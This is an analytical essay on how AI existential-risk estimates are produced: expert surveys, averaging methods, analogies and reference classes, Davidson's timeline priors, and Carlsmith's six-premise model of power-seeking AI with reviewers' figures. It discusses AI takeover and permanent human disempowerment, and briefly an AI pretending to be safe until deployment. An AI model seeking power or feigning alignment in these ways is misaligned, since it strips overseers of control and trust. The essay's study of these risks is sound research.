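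The survey asked how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median risk was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. This is the best evidence that people with a special interest in the danger didn't produce the result, but it also weakens the case for treating the 5% as expert opinion. The survey's example of "very little" was "I can't remember thinking about this." If people who have barely considered a question give the same median as everyone else, that median probably doesn't reflect much that AI researchers have learned.

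### AI safety leaders

People who work on these risks full time give much higher numbers. In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine agreed to make their answers public. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and the middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%.

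The last row of the table is from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Before a Harvard event about the dangers of AI, the audience answered a slightly altered version of ESPAI's plain question by choosing from ranges.

| Who answered | Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% | 16.2% |
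| AI authors, 2023 | the same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Safety leaders, 2026 | extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, cause not stated | 25% | 34% |
| Harvard audience | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, if development is unimpeded | 40–60% | 50.5% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. The leaders' question did not mention AI, so an answer could include nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and one respondent attributed most of their probability to the consequences of a civilizational collapse. The first and last surveys were also more than two years apart. Even so, who is asked seems to matter far more than how the risk question is worded. ESPAI's median ranged from 5% to 10% depending on the wording, while surveys of other groups produced figures of 25% and around 50%.

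Commenters on the leaders' survey objected that the attendees were there partly because of their beliefs. One said they came mainly from a single intellectual cluster, which he guessed does about 30% of the thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another said that people who expect human-level AI to be far away rarely become AI safety leaders, and that people who care mostly about AI's present harms tend to call themselves AI ethicists and wouldn't go to such a summit. An organizer agreed that a meeting about existential risk draws people with a particular outlook.

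The objection is correct, so the 25% can't serve as an independent check on whether the risk is high. A person who studied the arguments carefully and settled on 0.5% would probably find another job and so be missing from the survey. Selection affects ESPAI too, because someone convinced that advanced AI will probably kill everyone has a strong reason not to spend a career building it, and so might never publish at the conferences from which ESPAI draws its sample. Nobody has measured either effect. It would help to follow a group of students from before they chose a field, and compare the initial estimates of those who went into safety, those who went into other AI research and those who left.

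### Does knowing the arguments raise concern?

If the leaders are more worried because they know more, their estimates might deserve extra weight. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for a link between knowledge and concern. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had written machine learning papers, and 111 (about 10%) responded. They rated how well they knew several concepts from AI safety and from ordinary machine learning, and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. Agreement with statements is a less direct measure than a probability, but it can reveal some of the beliefs behind a probability.

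Field found two clusters of beliefs about AI, and people who accepted one belief in a cluster tended to accept the others. The beliefs in the first cluster are that AI is a controllable tool, that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. The beliefs in the second are that AI is an uncontrollable agent, that it will develop a drive to preserve itself, and that researchers ought to worry about catastrophe.

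Of the respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These percentages add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements, even though the statements belong to opposite clusters.

Many respondents didn't know the vocabulary of AI safety. Only 21% said they knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. The term refers to the idea that an AI system would seek certain things, such as its own survival, whatever its final goals. An earlier survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), likewise found that machine learning researchers were only moderately familiar with AI safety on average, although 68% thought it should have higher priority.

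In Field's data, people who knew these concepts were more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought that people can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a weak negative correlation (−0.23) with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated.

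Field leans toward the explanation that many skeptics are less worried because they have never come across the arguments. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already find AI frightening are more likely to read about AI safety and pick up its vocabulary. The sample included about ten safety researchers, most of whom had taken part in the same fellowship as Field. They knew the terms and were far more worried than the rest of the sample, so even this small group could account for a good part of the correlation of −0.23.

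Field randomly assigned each respondent in his study one of four short readings. Three warned about advanced technology: a passage on AI by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older essay by Bill Joy about several technologies, and a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the warnings had much the same effect as the news article. This is weak evidence against the idea that skeptics just need to hear the arguments, because the readings took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past them, or around 22 per reading.

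People can also understand an idea without knowing the term for it. About half of the respondents expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, more than twice as many as knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. The most worried respondents also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than the others, so a skeptic could reverse Field's reasoning and argue that they would worry less if they learned more engineering. The survey doesn't support either explanation more than the other.

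### How people arrive at their numbers

Survey teams have asked thousands of people for a probability, but there is little direct evidence of how anyone arrives at one. Interviews provide some. In 2022 the researcher Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts about the standard arguments for existential risk, and Field used 42 of the transcripts to choose his nine statements. The transcripts contain people's reasons for worrying or not worrying. A reason such as "we can just turn it off" explains why someone's probability is low, but not why it is 1% rather than 0.01%.

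A few of the safety leaders added comments to their answers. One argued that competition between companies and countries will lead to superintelligence, and couldn't see how humans would keep control of something so much more capable than themselves. This argument may be right, but it gives no basis for choosing between 40% and 80%. Another respondent answered more carefully, treating the question's two parts separately, but gave a number only for extinction (below 10%) and called the chance of permanent disempowerment "significant".

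Most of the published estimates are round numbers, which may be a sign that they were not calculated. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists eleven well-known people's estimates, including Eliezer Yudkowsky's at over 95%, Dan Hendrycks's at over 80%, Holden Karnofsky's at 50%, and Yoshua Bengio's at 20%. Leaving aside the two most extreme figures, every number on the list is a multiple of five except Christiano's 46%, which is also the one figure built up from separately estimated parts. Recent statements also use round numbers. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction and called this "ridiculously high". Hubinger also chose 10% as his lower bound.

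A round number can be an honest way to show that the speaker isn't claiming much precision, but rounding distorts low probabilities more. Rounding 52% to 50% changes almost nothing, while someone who thinks in steps of five percentage points has to express 1% or 0.2% as either 5% or zero. If the speaker says "at least 10%", readers can't tell whether they mean 11% or 60%.

People may also copy each other's estimates. Before the summit, its organizers circulated memos by attendees, and one critic described an echo chamber in which people are invited partly for their views, read memos by prominent members of the group, and then answer a survey. An organizer replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos and had thought about the subject long before. The dispute was mainly about which risks deserve more money, not about the probabilities. If the leaders were deferring to one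 another on the probability of disaster, their answers should have been closer together than 5% and 95%. But a person can defer to a few friends or a favorite author without the whole field agreeing, and this would not show up in a survey that collects only final numbers.

The estimates people give may also depend on their audience. In his resignation thread, which Zeteo reproduces, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press "to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. If so, people should give higher numbers in anonymous surveys than under their own names. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* didn't think an older survey fit this prediction, since three earlier anonymous surveys had produced notably lower estimates. But different people answered each survey, so the comparison can't show whether any one person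 says different things in public and in private. A better test would compare the same people's named and anonymous answers to the same question.

### Averaging is a choice too

The method used to combine many estimates of AI risk into one can change the result severalfold. If five researchers gave 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 63%, their median would be 5% and their mean 16.2%, the same as for the answers to ESPAI's plain question. If the highest estimate were 95% instead, the mean would rise to 22.6% and the median would stay at 5%.

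Median probabilities can also fail to add up to 100%. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the 2016 survey, the median answers for the five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, were 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%. These add up to 80%, although the five outcomes are meant to cover every possibility. This can happen even if each person's answers add up to 100%, because the medians can come from different people and a few high answers for one outcome don't affect its median.

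To combine forecasts of dates, ESPAI's team fits a curve to each respondent's answers and averages the curves. The combined 2023 forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027. That average could arise because the typical researcher thought there was a 10% chance, or because one in ten was sure of it and the rest thought it was impossible.

A further method works with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose that one forecaster gives extinction 0.1% and another gives it 20%. The arithmetic mean is 10.05%. In odds, the two estimates are 1 to 999 and 1 to 4. The geometric mean of the odds, which for two forecasters is the square root of their product, is

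√(1/999 × 1/4) ≈ 0.0158,

or about 1 to 63. That is a probability of about 1.6%, less than a sixth of the arithmetic mean.

The geometric mean is more sensitive than the arithmetic mean to changes in very low estimates. If the first forecaster lowered her estimate from one in a thousand to one in a million, the arithmetic mean would only fall from 10.05% to 10.00%, while the geometric mean would fall from 1.6% to 0.05%. If she said zero, the geometric mean would be zero regardless of anyone else's estimate.

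Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 0.1% and another puts it at 20%. The arithmetic mean is the right way to combine their estimates for someone who believes that one forecaster is right but has no idea which, because each figure then has an even chance of being correct. The geometric mean makes more sense if both forecasters are competent and each has part of the evidence, because a very low estimate may then reflect strong evidence that the other forecaster lacks. Choosing between the methods requires knowing why the forecasters disagree, and people who give unaided estimates haven't explained that.

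## Reasoning from analogies and reference classes

Researchers often start with a comparison when they explain an estimate of AI risk. In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo describes analogy as a reference class "with lower standards", because the cases can be few and only loosely alike. Worried experts and skeptics tend to start from different analogies.

### Other species

The best-known analogy compares the power AI could have over humans with the power humans have over other species. Ngo (2020) calls it the "second species" argument in *AGI safety from first principles*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental task a person can.) Humans control the world more than any other species does because their intelligence lets them coordinate and develop technology. According to the argument, AI systems will eventually be better at those tasks,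 and if their goals don't include obeying humans, humanity could become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

One analogy holds that AI is to humans as humans are to chimpanzees or gorillas. Envisioning's *Gorilla Problem* credits Stuart Russell with popularizing the gorilla version. Joe Carlsmith uses the comparison when he has only two sentences to explain AI risk, though he calls it "very far from airtight logic". The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a different analogy, a fable about sparrows who plan to raise an owl chick as their servant.

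AI Impacts lists two objections. One is that a calculator is better at arithmetic than any human but doesn't dominate anyone. The other is that humans may owe their power more to culture, meaning the knowledge they share and store, than to individual brainpower. Neither objection is very strong. Ngo's argument is about AI that is better than humans at all the tasks that let people keep control, not just one. And AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they inherit much of our culture.

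A more serious difference is that people build AI systems and choose how to train them, whereas chimpanzees did not design humans. That helps only if developers can reliably give an AI the aims they intend. Ngo's conclusion to *AGI safety from first principles* therefore restates the argument as separate claims, including that AI systems will pursue large-scale goals and that those goals will by default conflict with ours. Readers can assess each claim without relying on the analogy.

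Species with conflicting aims don't always displace each other. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* accepts that we may end up like the sparrows but suggests that other relationships are possible, such as mutualism, in which both species benefit. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer reverses the analogy and imagines humans whose aims are aligned with those of ants. One of them spears an anteater and cares more about killing it than about his own safety. Conitzer argues that no version of such a human would completely satisfy the ants.

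The analogy makes it plausible that a more intelligent group could decide what happens to a less intelligent one, but it doesn't help researchers choose between a 5% and a 50% chance that AI systems will want to harm us.

### Natural selection

Natural selection is the usual comparison for how an AI could acquire aims that nobody intended. Selection favored genes that left more copies of themselves, but it produced people who want food, sex and friendship, and who use contraception. In the analogy, training corresponds to selection, the training objective to reproduction, and the AI to humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that AI could cause extinction, uses the analogy to argue that an AI could understand exactly what its makers wanted and not care.

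Critics point out that natural selection could only change genes, which build a brain that then learns from its own experience. Training changes the AI's network directly, and developers can watch the results, adjust the objective and start again. Defenders of the analogy usually reply that developers mostly judge an AI by its behavior. An AI that shares the developers' aims and one that has merely learned what gets rewarded may behave identically in training but differently later.

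People disagree about how the original case, human evolution, turned out. Contraception suggests that selection failed to make us want what it rewarded, but there are more than 8 billion humans, which is a great success by the same measure. Human evolution proves that a process that rewards one thing can produce a mind that wants another, but we can't infer from a single case how often this happens.

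### Weapons, machines and programs

People who compare AI to nuclear weapons treat it as a technology that could kill on a huge scale, and AI companies or countries as rivals in an arms race. In 2023 Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The history of the bomb supports both pessimism and optimism. Governments built it despite fearing it, but they also negotiated treaties, and no one has used it in war since 1945.

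A bomb has no aims of its own, however, and nobody makes money by letting millions of people use one. Supporters of AI treaties reply that advanced chips, like enriched uranium, come from a small number of facilities that governments could monitor. Monitoring may make a treaty enforceable, but it doesn't resolve the worry about what an AI would do by itself. Before the first nuclear test, physicists used a theory of nuclear reactions to calculate whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and concluded that it couldn't. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a highly capable AI would behave.

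The economist Robin Hanson compares AI with farming and industry. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains, he expects many people to improve many technologies step by step, as gears led to the steam engine and then the railroad. He doesn't expect any single AI system to suddenly get far ahead of everyone else. Growth could still be extremely fast. Hanson estimates that the human population doubled every 230,000 years under hunting and every 860 years under farming, and that the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. He extrapolates to a next stage in which the economy doubles every week or two.

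Unlike steam engines, though, AI may do much of the research that improves it. One reply is that inventions still need factories, customers and permits. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. Driverless cars provided about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in late 2024. Mayland forecast 2.2% for 2027 by doubling that share every year, while the median expert forecast was 7.3%.

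Many skeptics compare AI with ordinary software, which people can write, debug and switch off, and conclude that people should be able to do the same with AI. The respondents in Field's survey who saw AI as a controllable tool seem to have had a similar comparison in mind. But programmers write ordinary software line by line and can usually trace a fault to its source, whereas nobody writes a trained AI model's behavior this way. A skeptic could answer that drug companies test medicines without fully understanding how they work. That answer is reasonable as long as the failures are small enough to learn from.

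*Digital Gorilla* (2026) rejects all comparisons of AI with products, platforms or infrastructure as an "analogy trap", because some AI systems are no longer just tools of existing institutions. Its alternative, treating these systems as a fourth actor in society alongside people, the state and businesses, is also an analogy.

### The reference class problem

Someone who estimates a probability by counting cases still has to decide which cases to count, though counting seems more rigorous than picking an analogy. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Suppose 1,000 people attend a rodeo and only 10 of them paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout. The chance that he didn't pay is 99% based on the whole crowd, 10% based on the Boy Scouts and 33% based on the Canadians.

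An insurance company can reduce the problem because it makes thousands of predictions and can drop the reference classes that predict badly. Forecasters of an unprecedented event can't test their reference classes this way.

The species analogy runs into the same difficulty when someone tries to turn it into a probability. How often does a species die out after a more intelligent one appears? At least five other kinds of human, including Neanderthals, were alive when *Homo sapiens* appeared, and all of them have died out. The general form of Laplace's rule adds one to the number of times the event happened and two to the number of cases. Five out of five therefore gives

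(5 + 1) / (5 + 2) ≈ 86%.

Using mammals as the reference class instead gives an extinction rate of less than 2%, because fewer than 100 of the roughly 6,000 species alive in 1500 have died out since then.

Both classes are defensible, and both counts have flaws. Nobody knows how much our ancestors contributed to the other humans' extinction, and 500 years is a short period for counting mammal extinctions. But better counts wouldn't settle which class to use. The other humans probably needed much the same food and land as our ancestors, while most mammals didn't. Choosing between 86% and 2% therefore requires deciding whether AI systems would compete with us for the things we need, which is a large part of the original dispute.

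### A formula for when AGI arrives

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, made an unusually thorough attempt to get a forecast from reference classes. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learns each year how much work and computing power has gone into AI, and that AGI has not yet arrived. He asked what probability this person should give in 2021 to AGI arriving by the end of 2036. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. The forecast does not estimate how dangerous AGI would be.

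Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the method, which treats AI research as a series of trials with the same unknown chance of success. Laplace's rule, applied to the 64 years from 1956 to 2020, gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But the rule would also have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. If each month counted as a trial, the ten-year figure would be 99%.

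Davidson's solution is to let the user choose the starting probability. The chance that the next trial succeeds is

E(p) = 1 / (N + n/v).

Here 1/N is the chance that the first trial would have succeeded, and n is the number of failures so far. The number of "virtual successes", v, measures how firmly the user believes the starting probability, so a smaller v makes each failure lower the estimate more. The user also decides what counts as a trial and when to start counting.

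With a first-trial probability of 1/300, v = 1 and one trial per year from 1956, the chance of success in 2021 was 1/(300 + 64), or 1/364. If that year failed, the chance for 2022 was 1/365, and so on. The chance of at least one success in the 16 years to 2036 is

1 − (363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379) = 16/379 ≈ 4.2%.

The 1/300 is Davidson's judgment after considering four reference classes:

| Reference class | Suggested first-trial probability | Davidson's view of the class |
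|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | above 1/3000; estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | most informative |
| Technologies that transform work and society | below 1/130 | somewhat informative |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100, or below 1/300 | weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | least informative |

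The conjectures have the best data, but Davidson doubts that solving one is much like building AGI. For the most relevant class, he lists 11 successes that took a median of 75 years, and he admits that a list of successes is biased. He considers all four arguments fairly weak and favors a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, which gives a 1.5% to 8.9% probability of AGI by 2036.

The start date matters a lot if the first-trial probability is high and very little if it is low. The table gives Davidson's probabilities of AGI by 2036.

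| Start date | First trial 1/1000 | First trial 1/300 | First trial 1/100 | First trial 1/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.23% |
| 1650 | 1.2% | 2.3% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| 1945 | 1.5% | 4.1% | 8.4% | 11% |
| 1956 | 1.5% | 4.2% | 8.9% | 12% |
| 2000 | 1.5% | 4.8% | 12% | 19% |

The start date of 2000 is roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, the first digital computer dates from 1945, and philosophers began trying to represent reasoning in symbols around 1650. The argument for 5000 BC is that people have always tried to automate their work, but technology advanced so slowly in ancient times that it is unreasonable to count every year as a full trial. When Davidson gave those years less weight, the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 counted as only about 140 to 220 trials, and a first-trial probability of 1/300 gave about 3%.

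The definition of a trial matters more. Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers, and each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system. Both had been growing quickly, so the years to 2036 would contain many trials. His central estimates rose to 8% for researchers and 15% for computing power. He set weights by intuition, giving 30% to each of the three ways of counting and 10% to AGI being impossible, and arrived at 8% overall. Other plausible inputs gave results from 1% to 18%.

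A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* objected that AI research has no clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson's report partly anticipates this objection. He also tested models in which AGI requires several steps in sequence. After a few decades, the yearly chances of success in these models were within a factor of two of his own estimates.

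A bigger weakness is that the method ignores how close AGI seems to be. Nobody had built AGI in Davidson's sense by December 2026, so the yearly version counts six more failures. It now gives about 2.6% for the next ten years, down from 2.7% for the ten years after 2020, even though AI progressed rapidly in between. Davidson knew about this limitation and offered the result as a starting point that other evidence should change. But a starting point of a few percent does little to determine the final estimate when the other evidence is so strong.

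The report is more useful as a reply to the view that decades of failure make AGI unlikely soon. In Davidson's framework, a probability of AGI by 2036 well below 5% has to come mainly from having believed, before anyone tried to build AGI, that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

### The dispute over the outside view

A forecaster takes what psychologists call the outside view by ignoring the details of a case and looking at how similar cases turned out. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline but finished 1 day before. When the researchers asked when they had finished similar work in the past, the students correctly said 1 day before. They would have predicted better by relying on their record than by thinking about their plans.

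Hanson and Yudkowsky have long disagreed about whether this lesson applies to AI. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, argued that no past situation is similar enough and that people tend to choose an analogy after deciding on the conclusion. Hanson replied that the article they were discussing did not require such close similarity.

Yudkowsky's 2010 essay *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* calls the problem "reference class tennis". One blogger had grouped belief in a technological singularity with other beliefs in a coming new world, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson chose the class that includes farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a class, it would be the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and he would conclude that people who expect things to go on much as before will look foolish. Whatever happens, someone could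 say afterward that it resembled their class. He accepts the outside view in the students' case because their essays are like repeated draws from the same barrel.

In the comments, Hanson objected that he had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments for years and had never tried to end the discussion with one extrapolation. He sees inside and outside views as ends of a continuum, with outside views relying on surface features already known to be useful and inside views relying on longer chains of inference about internal workings. He proposed that each side examine how well its favorite concepts, such as "self-improving" AI, had worked for other people. This is fair, but it won't settle the argument if nobody has applied those concepts to cases similar enough to AI to test them.

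Kokotajlo complains that people now use "outside view" for many different things, including reference classes, trend extrapolation, deference to surveys, corrections for bias and the feeling that an idea is too weird to be true. His lists of outside and inside views both include Ajeya Cotra's well-known AI forecasting model. He guesses that only about 20% of uses of the term involve a reference class, and worries that people find the rest credible because of experiments that tested something else. He recommends dropping the term and naming the actual method.

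A reviewer of Kokotajlo's post replied that people also misuse the words "truth" and "entropy", and that remembering to take the outside view had often made the reviewer's own beliefs more accurate. Another reader still found it useful to distinguish between pattern-based reasoning and reasoning about mechanisms. Even so, Kokotajlo's advice seems right for published estimates of AI risk, because readers need to know whether an "outside view" estimate of 1% comes from a count of past cases or from a feeling that doom sounds like science fiction.

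Forecasters who defend base rates, or how often something happened in past cases, usually start with them and then weigh other evidence, as the Good Judgment Project's best forecasters tended to do. Mayland does the same. For driverless cars, he started from their existing share of trips, looked at how earlier technologies had spread, and then imagined why his forecast might be wrong. He had a measured series of car trips to start from, but people forecasting an AI takeover have no comparable data.

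### Predictions that could be checked

A forecast about mathematics will eventually test one reference class. The Forecasting Research Institute asked Mayland and others for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute announced the problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved one of them by the time of the forecast. One solution in 25 years implies about an 18% chance of another solution in the next five. Mayland thought it fairer to count from when the problems first arose, about 100 years ago on average, which lowers the chance to about 5%.

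Mayland adopted neither figure. He gave 40% for 2030, mainly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said that his company might be about a year and a half from solving one. The median forecasts of experts and superforecasters were both about 20%. Mayland gave only 2% for 2027 because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and acceptance. The forecasts for 2030 have not been formally resolved.

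Even an AI proof of a famous conjecture doesn't help much in choosing between the grand analogies, because it is compatible with both Ngo's and Yudkowsky's views. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* records that in 2021 Ngo predicted AI would become superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of research before a certain trend broke. He thought that Yudkowsky disagreed. Yudkowsky replied that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends, but he expected trouble from AI that could design nanomachinery.

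Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about how AI will take off, but no observation so far has settled the question. The world economy isn't doubling every two weeks, and no single AI system has suddenly taken over. Paul Christiano proposed watching whether world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Yudkowsky readily predicted that it won't, because he expects fairly ordinary growth until everyone suddenly dies, in which case no one would be left to confirm his prediction.

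The evolution analogy has had one modest success. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained AI agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end. The agents were still competent, but they had learned a different aim from the intended one, much as one would expect from the analogy. One could also expect this from ordinary machine learning, though, because training never separated the coin from the end of the level.

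Researchers have also used analogies with childhood and evolution to estimate when AGI will arrive. Davidson considered the hypothesis that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the time developers train a system with as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years, about 10²⁴ operations. Developers have passed that amount without building AGI, which is only weak evidence against the hypothesis because it gave even odds. The corresponding figure for all of animal evolution is about 10⁴¹ operations, so basing the estimate on evolution instead of childhood raises the computation required by a factor of 10¹⁷.

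## Breaking the risk into a chain of conditions

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) splits the worry behind the "second species" comparison into six premises, estimates how likely each one is if the earlier ones are true, and multiplies these probabilities. Carlsmith worked at the time for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds a lot of research on AI risk. Other people have since entered their own numbers for the same premises, so readers can see where they disagree.

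Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power in unintended ways will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe is an event that drastically reduces the value of the future open to humanity, which could mean permanent disempowerment rather than extinction. The estimate excludes other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power for themselves.

### Six premises

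The premises are about what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). An APS system beats the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as research, hacking or persuasion. It makes plans and carries them out, and it understands reasonably well what it could gain from having power over people.

| Premise | What has to be true by 2070, given the earlier premises | Carlsmith's probability |
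|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Developers can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that don't seek unintended power are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| High-impact failures | Deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
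| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%.

The 65% is Carlsmith's own forecast, informed by Open Philanthropy's research on when powerful AI will arrive. He doesn't argue for it, and he invites readers to replace it with their own. He gives the incentives condition 80% because he expects planning and strategic awareness to help with many of the tasks people want done. The other 20% mostly covers the possibility that collections of narrow systems could do the same work.

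Carlsmith gives alignment difficulty a probability of 40%, although he expects it to be very hard to build an APS system that would never seek unintended power, whatever the circumstances. A developer only needs the system to behave in the circumstances it will actually meet, and can also limit its abilities and monitor it. Training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. A system could pretend to be safe until people deploy it, but he considers that a fairly specific behavior and expects people to be looking for it.

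A trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith expects smaller accidents to come first and give people a chance to respond. He also expects the least careful developers to deploy risky systems anyway, and others to follow to avoid falling behind. Going from a trillion dollars of damage to the loss of all human control is another big step, and he gives it a 40% chance. He admits that he hadn't thought much about the final premise.

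He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. When he tried low and high figures for every premise, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%. The notes announcing the change give no reason and no new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell whether he had come to expect APS systems sooner or to think them more dangerous. Small increases could account for the change, since raising each of the first five probabilities by a seventh, so that 65% becomes 74% and 40% becomes 46%, roughly doubles the product. But without the new inputs, readers can't distinguish the newer figure from an unaided estimate.

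### Other people's numbers

Twelve reviewers of the report gave overall probabilities ranging from 0.00002%, or one in five million, to more than 77%, with a median just under 3%. The table shows six reviewers' figures alongside Carlsmith's original ones, all in percent. The overall figures are as each person stated them, and some people didn't get theirs by multiplying.

| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
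|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | no answer | 2 |
| Anonymous reviewer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |

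Wallace and the anonymous reviewer both estimate the risk at 2%, for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace doubts that anyone will be able to build APS systems by 2070, but if they become possible, his figures give a 17% chance that they disempower humanity, compared with 8% on Carlsmith's figures. His total is therefore lower than Carlsmith's even though he considers the technology about twice as dangerous. The reviewer expects APS systems to arrive and to be hard to align, but thinks people will learn from early failures before one causes a trillion dollars of damage. News that APS systems were about to arrive should therefore raise Wallace's estimate roughly tenfold and barely change the reviewer's, a difference that the two totals alone don't reveal.

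Thorstad, a philosopher, doubts that AI systems would seek power by default or that humans would lose power permanently. His total is so low because he puts alignment difficulty at 0.1% and disempowerment at 0.5%. If he had used Carlsmith's 40% for both, his total would be 0.7%.

The product of Kokotajlo's six probabilities is about 84 times the product of Aschenbrenner's. Their estimates differ by a factor of almost 5 on disempowerment, 3 on timelines, and about 2 each on alignment difficulty and catastrophe. They hardly differ on incentives. Kokotajlo expected a poor response to early warnings, while Aschenbrenner thought that people could correct most failures because many AI systems and institutions would keep each other in check.

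### What the superforecasters doubted

Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, asked superforecasters how likely the same premises were. They first answered alone, then questioned each other's reasoning as a team, and made their last updates in May 2023. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gives their median for each premise. Each figure in the last two columns of the table is the product of the probabilities from the first row through that row.

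| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith, product so far | Superforecasters, product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 21% | 42% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 14% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters' total was much lower than Carlsmith's, even though they thought it more likely than he did that powerful AI is coming and that it will be hard to align. They were more hopeful that people would prevent a trillion-dollar disaster, but multiplying the probabilities up to that point still gives similar results, 14% for Carlsmith and 10% for the superforecasters. Nearly all of the remaining gap comes from their estimates of whether such a disaster would end in the permanent loss of human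 control, and whether that loss would be an existential catastrophe.

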